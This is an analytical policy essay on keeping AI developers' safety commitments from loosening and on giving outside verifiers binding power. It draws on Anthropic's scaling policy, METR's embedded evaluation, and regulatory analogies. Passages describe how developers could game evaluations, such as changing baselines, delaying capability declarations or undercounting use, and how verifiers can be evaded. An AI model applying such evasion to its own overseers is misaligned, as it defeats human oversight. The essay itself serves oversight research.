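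How well a commitment resists loosening depends on who can undo it. A company can quickly withdraw a public promise, with some damage to its reputation. Requiring board approval adds people who might object, though they share the company's commercial interests. A contract lets an outside party enforce the promise; a hospital, for example, could reserve the right to end its contract if the developer drops a safety check. But customers protect their own interests rather than other people's, and some would prefer weaker safeguards. Laws are the hardest to undo but also the slowest to correct, so they are better suited to requiring outcomes and procedures than particular controls.

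### How existing ratchets have performed

Under the US Clean Water Act, factories and sewage plants need a permit to discharge pollution, which they renew about every five years. In 1987 Congress added an anti-backsliding rule, which generally forbids a new permit from setting looser limits than the old one. The exceptions include major alterations to the plant, events outside the owner's control, and new information that would have justified a looser limit originally. Revised regulations and test methods don't count as new information. If a plant installs the required equipment and runs it properly but still misses the limit, the regulator may relax the limit to what the plant achieves. Even then, the limit can't be looser than national minimum standards.

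These exceptions have kept the rule workable for almost forty years. Its effect on pollution is hard to isolate, since cities and factories had built a lot of treatment equipment before 1987. The rule also leaves some room for offsetting, because an addition to a plant can justify a looser limit.

American air regulators adopted a stricter policy in 1995. A factory that became subject to the toughest standards for toxic air pollution had to meet them permanently, even if it later cut its emissions below the threshold that had triggered them. The Environmental Protection Agency dropped this policy in 2018, arguing that it gave factories no reason to cut emissions below the threshold. Critics replied that factories already far below the threshold could now pollute more, up to just under it. Both effects are plausible, and a rule that gradually relaxed some requirements as emissions fell would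 have reduced both.

Other standards are based on the best performer. Under Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, officials find the most efficient product of each type, and every manufacturer's average has to reach roughly that level by a deadline. Refrigerator efficiency improved by 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, compared with the about 30 percent officials had expected. Some of this improvement appeared only in the test, which Japan revised in 2006 because it understated electricity use in real homes. The program still shows that a moving standard can speed up improvement, probably because the leading manufacturer already meets the new target while its rivals have to catch up.

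The Paris climate agreement has a weaker ratchet. Countries submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go beyond the last, but nobody can penalize a country that falls short. In 2020 Brazil left its 2030 target at 43 percent below 2005 emissions but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. This increased its permitted emissions in 2030 from 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil reversed the change in 2023. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

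Pledges have improved overall. In 2015, the UN Environment Programme projected that the original pledges would lead to 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming. Its projection for the 2025 pledges was 2.3 to 2.5 degrees, though part of the improvement is due to cheaper solar power. An AI developer could easily copy Brazil's method by keeping a promised percentage but changing the test or baseline used to calculate it.

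### Why a ratchet can hold safety back

Soviet planners raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers learned to beat the plan only slightly. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because they expect good performance to raise their target.

Suppose that each year a better misuse filter costs a developer $10 million and prevents 30 incidents. In the first year it attracts $12 million of business from nervous customers. By the second year those customers have stopped worrying, and it attracts only $5 million.

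| Rule and choice | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Total profit | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratchet: adopt, then drop | $2 million | 0 | $2 million | 30 |
| Ratchet: adopt and keep | $2 million | −$5 million | −$3 million | 60 |
| Ratchet: never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would adopt the filter for a year if it were free to drop the filter afterward. Under a ratchet, a rule against loosening commitments later, the developer is better off never adopting the filter, so the rule prevents none of the 60 incidents it was meant to prevent.

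Whether the developer adopts the filter depends on how much it expects the filter to bring in. If the filter had an even chance of bringing in $12 million or $5 million in the second year, the developer would expect to make $0.5 million overall and would adopt it. A standard that binds both the developer and its rivals also helps. If customers couldn't leave for a competitor with a weaker filter, the filter might be worth $9 million in the second year, and the developer would come out $1 million ahead.

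In experiments reported in 2011 by the economists Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, participants held back when good work would count against them later, but this nearly disappeared when employers or workers had to compete. However, competitors can agree to hold back together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

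An AI developer can similarly hold back by declaring a dangerous capability late, if the declaration triggers expensive safeguards. SiliconANGLE noted that three months before Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met, the company was already "less confident" that it was still below the threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic also admits in its securities filings that it noticed a significant acceleration in its research only after it had happened.

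None of this shows deliberate delay. Most of the relevant researchers at both Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. With evidence like this, the public can't tell whether a developer is honestly unsure or waiting for a convenient date.

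A developer could also keep a better safeguard secret so that nobody expects it to use the safeguard forever. It has less reason to do this when publication would mainly pressure rivals to raise their minimum standards than when it would bind only the developer itself.

### Anthropic's promise of equal or stronger protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closest to a ratchet in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The company may change particular measures but promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This sensibly sets a minimum level of protection while letting Anthropic replace an outdated filter.

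The baseline is less clear. The policy also requires filters at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic compares future protections with those in place in February 2026. If it strengthened its filters and later returned to the February level, it would meet both fixed minimums but break a promise never to weaken protection. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness because attackers adapt, so filters of constant quality could stop a smaller share of attacks over time. The promise also doesn't limit how many people use the models.

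Protection can also lapse without anyone deciding to loosen it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. A company that promises equal protection needs to test for it continuously, or it can break the promise for months without knowing.

A broader clause covers every safeguard that Anthropic describes in its risk reports. The company must either keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, and should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This is a useful default, but it lets the company explain a change after making it. Reports appear every three to six months and may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a change could go unreported for about seven months. The clause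 also gives the company an incentive to write vague descriptions, which are easier to stay in line with.

Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard resembles Top Runner without the deadline. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence of the improvement, so a rival that keeps its methods secret will seldom trigger it. But it avoids the ratchet effect, because a developer that publishes a better safeguard raises Anthropic's target rather than its own.

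### The safety roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals, not "hard commitments". The company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. By October 19, 2026, it had closed five goals it set in February, according to its archive.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
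| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no new dated goal followed |
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Started by April 2; the company later moved one project's first phase from May 15 to September 30 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete by July 8 |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired October 19 |
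| Find ways around the weapons filters better than outside hackers do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6 |

The clearest success is an automated system for testing Anthropic's biological weapons filters. In 24 comparisons with the outsiders Anthropic pays to break these filters, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. But Anthropic removes completed goals from the roadmap, and the roadmap doesn't make them permanent minimums. A ratchet would require the company to keep its internal testing at least this good.

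The constitution goal shows how a goal can be loosened. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it changed the 90 days to begin later, when it deploys a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. That is a fair reason, though a check that usually finds nothing may still catch a rare fault. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, even though the company thinks AI could automate its research as soon as early 2027.

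On the whole this is a respectable record. Anthropic finished most of the work, admitted shortfalls and kept the old wording online, which lets outsiders spot the changes. But it graded itself, so outsiders can't be sure whether it retired a goal because the goal was unhelpful or because it was hard.

### How companies amend their frameworks

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences. The procedure is the same for loosening as for tightening, and it requires neither a notice period nor agreement from anyone outside the company's governance.

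Anthropic amended the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as version 3.2, which let the trust demand an external review of a risk report. Others loosened it, most importantly by dropping the commitment to pause. In 2024, after finishing a set of tests three days past its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to gain access through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees who could steal the model.

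Both explanations are reasonable, and a ban on all loosening might have produced worse tests. However, in each case the company that decided the requirement was too strict was the one that had to meet it.

Changes to a threshold need special attention because they can loosen every safeguard attached to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes two revised capability thresholds among its policy changes. Under the current wording, steady or slowing AI progress doesn't meet the threshold for automated research, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. A developer could address suspicion about such changes by applying both the old and new definitions for a year and publishing both results.

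Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models assist with research is easier to undo, because version 3.4 of its policy predates the wait. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the company's recent voluntary steps over time. Until the company does so, it could end the wait without amending the policy.

OpenAI's procedure is similar. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee can oversee the decision. When OpenAI published that version, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, noticed that it no longer made a general promise to safety-test fine-tuned models. OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. Similarly, Google published new AI principles in February 2025 without announcing that it had dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic's detailed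 changelog is better than what either company provided, although Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for its 2026 rewrite.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes silent changes riskier. Large frontier developers must follow their published frameworks and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore sets a procedure for changing a framework, but a company can still lower its standards if it explains why.

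### Rules for loosening a commitment

A better amendment rule would let the developer tighten a commitment immediately but require it to publish any loosening 60 days ahead, with the old and new wording side by side. If the developer left a loosening out of the notice, the old wording would stay in force. This takes almost no effort and would deal with most unannounced removals, but notice alone won't stop a company that is willing to accept criticism.

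Loosening a commitment should therefore also require consent from someone who doesn't profit from the change, such as a regulator. The grounds for loosening could be modeled on those in the Clean Water Act: a real change in circumstances, a technical mistake in the original rule, or new evidence about the risk. A competitor's conduct or a revised test wouldn't be enough on its own.

Specific controls need an expiry date because a rule against loosening commitments can also preserve bad controls. For years, security guidance told organizations to make people change their passwords regularly. The US standards agency advised against this in 2017, partly because people responded by choosing weaker passwords. A control might expire after two years unless the developer shows that it still helps. The required level of protection would not expire, so the developer would have to either keep the control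 or replace it with one that protects as well.

Two filters with equal test scores may not protect equally well. Suppose the old filter misses 20 of 2,000 attack prompts and the new one misses 20 of another 2,000. In the long run, the new filter could plausibly miss 50% more attacks than the old one. With 20,000 prompts for each filter, that margin shrinks to about 17%. The evaluator should include new attacks and run both filters on real traffic before the developer switches off the old one. If staff would monitor less because they trust the new filter, the comparison should cover the filter and the monitoring together.

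To limit the ratchet effect, a developer should be able to try a new safeguard for a fixed period before it becomes a minimum. In the two-year example, a one-year trial would prevent 30 incidents instead of none. The trial has to leave existing safeguards in place. The developer also shouldn't use it to justify a wider release, because the developer could then drop the safeguard when the trial ends and keep the extra users.

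## Giving outside verifiers binding power

Risk ceilings, approved scopes and rules against loosening safeguards all depend on figures that the developer usually produces itself. In external verification, someone the developer doesn't control checks those figures. To catch behavioral offsetting, the verifier has to check how people use the system as well as whether the safeguard works.

Suppose a developer has promised to stay below 0.5 serious failures a year. It reports one serious failure per 10 million uses and 4 million uses a year, or 0.4 failures a year. Testing the safeguard confirms the failure rate, but a verifier who also reads the server logs finds 12 million uses, because the developer left out its own staff and the customers who reach the model through a cloud company. The safeguard works as claimed, but the model causes 1.2 serious failures a year, more than twice the limit.

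The verifier therefore needs usage logs, a record of the permissions that customers and staff give the model, and evidence of how often people still review its work.

### From self-report to a veto

| Level | What the verifier does | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Nothing, since the developer assesses itself | Whatever the developer decides |
| Outside comment | Reads the developer's assessment and gives an opinion | Criticism, if the opinion is public |
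| Audit | Gathers its own evidence and compares it with a set standard | A failed audit, which customers may act on |
| Audit backed by a regulator | Also sends its findings to an authority | Fines or an order to stop, usually after release |
| Approval | Decides whether the evidence is good enough | No release |

Most AI companies' written commitments rely almost entirely on self-reporting. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, let alone outside audit.

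The last two levels differ most when breaking a rule is profitable. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early. A $1 million fine won't deter it even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the fine has to exceed $200 million. A veto works without any fine, because the developer can't earn the $100 million until the verifier agrees.

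### The Gujarat experiment

A veto does little good if the verifier tells the developer what it wants to hear. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants, in which 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and the rest stayed under the old one.

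Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing auditors who were more honest.

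The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If readings follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear. The auditors had no power to stop a plant themselves, but their reports went to a regulator that could close it.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment by the same team over the same period, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Average pollution hardly changed, partly because the extra visits mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish. Accurate checks seem to change behavior when someone is willing and able to act on the results.

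An AI regulator could copy the common pool by charging every frontier developer a levy and paying verifiers from it. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of each verifier's tests. Random assignment is harder because only a few organizations can assess a frontier model, so the regulator might have to rotate them instead. The experiment introduced several changes at once, so it is hard to know how much of the effect would remain if a regulator copied only some of them.

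### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest any outside group has had to a frontier developer so far. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirmed in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

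Earlier reviews relied much more on what Anthropic chose to write down. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February risk report, evaluators saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

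METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research went further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

Readers with private access could see doubts that the public couldn't. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true factor above 2 plausible. A reader of the public version would have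 been too confident that the speedup was less than a doubling.

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not all of its evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. For the research assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

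When a House of Commons committee asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, wrote to the committee that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

METR also has no power to stop a training run or a release. Five days after METR published its doubts about the July models, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. METR's view may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic was free to ignore it.

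### The outside-review clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's written policy guarantees outside reviewers much less than METR now has. It requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated research) and the public version has significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from judging whether to agree with the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time.

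The condition about redactions makes some sense, because outsiders can criticize a report they can read in full. But an unredacted report still relies on the developer's own measurements. If the developer undercounts its internal use, publishing the full report won't reveal the mistake.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board and getting the trust's approval. They must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They should also have reasons to be candid, so the policy rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

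The reviewers receive an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticize the company's reasoning, redactions and conduct during the review, but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

The outside reviewers' opinion isn't binding, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. It also tends to come late. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after it goes to the board and trust, so their comments on models already in use could appear 37 days after the board received it. Anthropic will try to move toward finishing the outside review before the board and trust conduct theirs.

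Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

Anthropic could strengthen the clause without giving reviewers a full veto. It could make review the default for every risk report and agree not to expand a model's use until it has answered the reviewer's objections in writing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to working with new review organizations, which would give people a reason to found them.

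### What the White House accord and the laws require

In September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators, but an auditor with far less access than METR has could satisfy it.

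The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The government also reviews advanced models, but companies choose whether to take part. When officials briefed companies in August on the framework for these reviews, they wouldn't comment on whether they would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

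The EU's code of practice is more specific, requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks. A signatory can skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The first exception depends mostly on how the models' capabilities and safeguards compare, so it could apply to a safer model even if ten times as many people will use it.

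The evaluators can't block a release, but the developer has to include their findings in its report to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

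California's SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, but large frontier developers must describe any role outside evaluators played in a report published with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could help detect offsetting that never reaches the public. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a developer's own framework.

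New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication | Power to stop a release |
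|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Takes no payment, but needs Anthropic's consent to be there | Publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | None |
| White House accord | Not specified | Required but not defined | Auditor reports to a board committee | None |
| EU code | Enough to test the model | Required, but the developer picks the evaluator | Findings go to the AI Office | None for the evaluator; the Commission can order withdrawal |
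| SB 53 | None required | No outside evaluator required | Developer publishes its own reports | None; fines only |
| RAISE Act | None required | No outside evaluator required | Developer publishes its own framework | None; fines only |

### How verification fails

A verifier that depends on a developer can be biased even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access and computing credits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges points out that accountants with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

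METR discloses these ties, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold, so it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. But Anthropic can choose not to renew METR's access, which must make a harsh verdict harder to write. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict of interest because it also sells help with adopting Claude to other companies.

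Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have much larger teams and the legal power to order changes. But even they can look in the wrong place. In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none sat in the office whose trades lost the bank $6.2 billion that year. Aviation regulators missed the most dangerous change to the 737 MAX because Boeing didn't properly tell them about it. Evaluators should therefore be able to choose which teams and records they examine.

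A narrow assessment can also mislead people who read only its conclusion. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a favorable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the concern is valid. For offsetting, the most serious omission would be exposure, because an evaluator could approve a filter without checking how many people use the model behind it.

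Evaluators also have little time. METR's eleven-week assessment took about half a person-year of work to address one question about one company. METR conceded in an earlier review that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

Finally, a clean report is itself a safeguard, and people can change their behavior in response to it. Suppose an audit finds faults, and repairing them cuts failures per use by 30 percent. Customers then see the words "independently verified" and use the model 60 percent more. Total failures rise by 12 percent, so the offset fraction is 1.4.

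Before the 2008 financial crisis, top credit ratings let US banks hold more mortgage debt with the same capital. The rules required a bank to hold $4 of its own capital against $100 of mortgages but only $1.60 against $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, so the same capital could support two and a half times as much of the securities. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

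To limit this response, an AI verifier's report should be valid only within a stated operating scope, including a maximum volume of use.

### What a verifier should be able to block

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to audit claims about loss of control. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that others can develop standards.

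METR's figures support the concern. Its main estimate is that capabilities on Anthropic's index are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis. If a doubling in the rate of improvement triggered a veto, the choice of method could determine whether a release went ahead.

Many facts that matter for offsetting are much easier to settle. An evaluator can count uses, list the model's permissions, check that monitoring is running, and test a filter against a standard the developer accepted in advance. The veto should cover these facts first. A release or expansion would stop if use exceeded the approved amount, if a required safeguard was missing, or if the developer withheld the records needed to check. The verifier would publish an opinion on disputed forecasts, and a regulator would decide.

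Even a careful verifier will sometimes block a safe release. Suppose 10 of 100 planned releases are unsafe, and the verifier blocks 8 of those but also 9 of the 90 safe ones. More than half of its 17 refusals are mistakes. The veto is still worthwhile if an unsafe release does more harm than delaying about 1.1 safe ones, which is likely for catastrophic risks but doubtful for minor errors. Developers need a quick way to appeal to a different team, and existing uses should continue during the dispute unless they are also unsafe.

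Secrecy is a harder problem. Every outsider with deep access could leak a trade secret or have their account stolen by a spy, and publishing the evidence could help competitors catch up. But if the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the verifier. The regulator could choose and pay a second cleared team to examine the redacted material and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion. That would also have given the Commons committee something to rely on besides Anthropic's word and METR's.

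Without a law, a company can give a verifier a veto by contract, but it could end the contract after a refusal it dislikes. The contract should therefore run for several years and require the consent of someone outside management to end it early. If the company ends it early anyway, it should have to announce this and freeze any expansion until a new verifier has finished its assessment.

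## Deciding which safeguards to publicize

People can only respond to protection they know about or can sense. An unpublicized safeguard should therefore lose less of its benefit to offsetting than a well-advertised one. Trammell mentions raising safety secretly as the extreme case.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose a safeguard makes each use of a system r times safer, but users believe it makes each use p times safer. If they expand their exposure by a factor of p^b, where b measures how strongly they respond, total risk becomes

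p^b ÷ r

of its earlier level. The table uses a safeguard that makes each use four times safer, with b = 0.5.

| What users believe about each use | Growth in exposure | Total risk afterwards | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safer than before | None | 25% | 0 |
| Twice as safe | 1.4 times | 35% | 0.14 |
| Four times as safe, which is correct | 2 times | 50% | 0.33 |
| Sixteen times as safe | 4 times | 100% | 1 |

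Secrecy saves a third of the benefit here, but exaggeration loses all of it. Avoiding exaggeration therefore matters more than hiding the truth.

A safeguard may not stay secret, because users who see fewer mistakes will work out that the system has improved. It can stay secret longer when the harm it prevents is rare, since users would seldom have seen that harm anyway. Secrecy can also do harm even when it works, because people may avoid uses that have become safe enough to be worthwhile.

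### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes let a driver keep steering while braking hard. In a Munich trial described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned a company's taxi drivers to cars with or without them. The company's taxis had 747 accidents from 1981 to 1983, and those with antilock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Observers who rode along on 113 trips, without knowing which brakes each taxi had, found that drivers with antilock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

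The offset fraction was apparently close to 1. But the trial had no group of drivers who had the brakes without knowing it, so it can't show how much of the response depended on drivers knowing they had them.

In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) describe a test-track experiment in which 40 people drove with antilock brakes and another 40 with ordinary brakes. Everyone in the antilock group first heard about the brakes' benefits, and half of them also practiced emergency stops for 30 minutes. Only the people who had practiced with antilock brakes drove significantly faster than those with ordinary brakes, although both antilock groups pressed the brake pedal harder. People may therefore offset a safeguard more when they have felt it work than when they have only heard about it.

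Mazzae and colleagues found little sign that drivers on public roads go faster when their vehicles have antilock brakes. They measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles at four sites on Ohio highways, then used the license plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Those vehicles averaged 69.9 miles per hour and the others 69.5, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Even if the difference were real, it would raise the risk of a fatal crash by only about 2 percent, based on the rule of thumb that this risk grows with the fourth power of speed.

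Drivers' ignorance of their brakes may explain the contrast with Munich. In a related national survey, 18 percent of drivers didn't know whether their vehicle had antilock brakes, and 65 percent of those who drove with them had received no instruction about their benefits beforehand. A taxi driver who drives the same car every day is much more likely to notice what its brakes can do.

However, the Ohio study could have missed a response. It covered only daytime traffic on divided highways, mostly on straight stretches, and measured only speed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) observed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport. It also found no link between antilock brakes and speed, but taxis with the brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. The researchers hadn't assigned the brakes at random, so other differences between the taxis may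 have contributed.

Knowing about the brakes didn't always change how people drove. In another experiment in the American program, drivers knew they had antilock brakes and had practiced with them. When a foam car suddenly moved into their path, they pressed the pedal no harder than drivers with ordinary brakes. The brake studies suggest that knowing about a safeguard makes offsetting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

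### Drugs that prevent HIV

Blinded medical trials can separate protection from knowledge of it, because some participants get a drug and others a placebo without being told which. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* warns that the standard comparison between these groups can't measure risk compensation. Both groups have similar beliefs about their protection, so any extra risk-taking those beliefs cause occurs in both groups and doesn't show up in the comparison.

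*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) compared participants by which treatment they believed they were receiving. In the trial, 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries received either a daily HIV prevention pill or a placebo. After 12 weeks, 553 people thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 didn't know.

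Among participants who hadn't reported receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who believed they had the placebo. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so a moderate increase is still possible. The two groups also showed no difference in syphilis infections, which don't depend on honest answers.

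The people who thought they had the drug had reported more partners before taking any pills, an average of 12.8 in three months compared with 7.7. An evaluator who looked only at behavior during the trial could have mistaken this difference for offsetting. The same mistake could happen with an AI safeguard if the heaviest users are the most likely to read about it.

Even this was a weak test of what people do when they feel safe. Only about a third of those who thought they were getting the drug rated it as highly effective, the trial's results hadn't yet been published, and everyone received monthly counseling on reducing risk.

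*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* reports an open-label trial, in which participants knew what they were taking. The trial randomly assigned 544 men in England to start a preventive drug immediately or after a year. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, an 86 percent reduction in the infection rate. The researchers saw signs of risk compensation among some users, but other sexually transmitted infections were no more common in the immediate group.

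The blinded trial had found a reduction of only 44 percent overall, but 92 percent among participants with detectable levels of the drug in their blood. The populations differed, so the comparison is rough, but people who know that a pill works have a better reason to take it. Publicizing a safeguard that needs the user's cooperation can therefore add more protection than it removes. For example, an AI system's warning that an answer is uncertain can only help users who see it.

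Later evidence is mixed. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to immediate or delayed referral for the drug. Immediate referral raised the share who reported using condoms with all of their last three clients by 11 percentage points, the opposite of offsetting. But the analysis included only 308 of the women and relied on self-reports. Toh and colleagues also note that risk compensation seems more evident in recent studies, mostly of men who have sex with men, which is consistent with people responding more as they learn how well the drug works.

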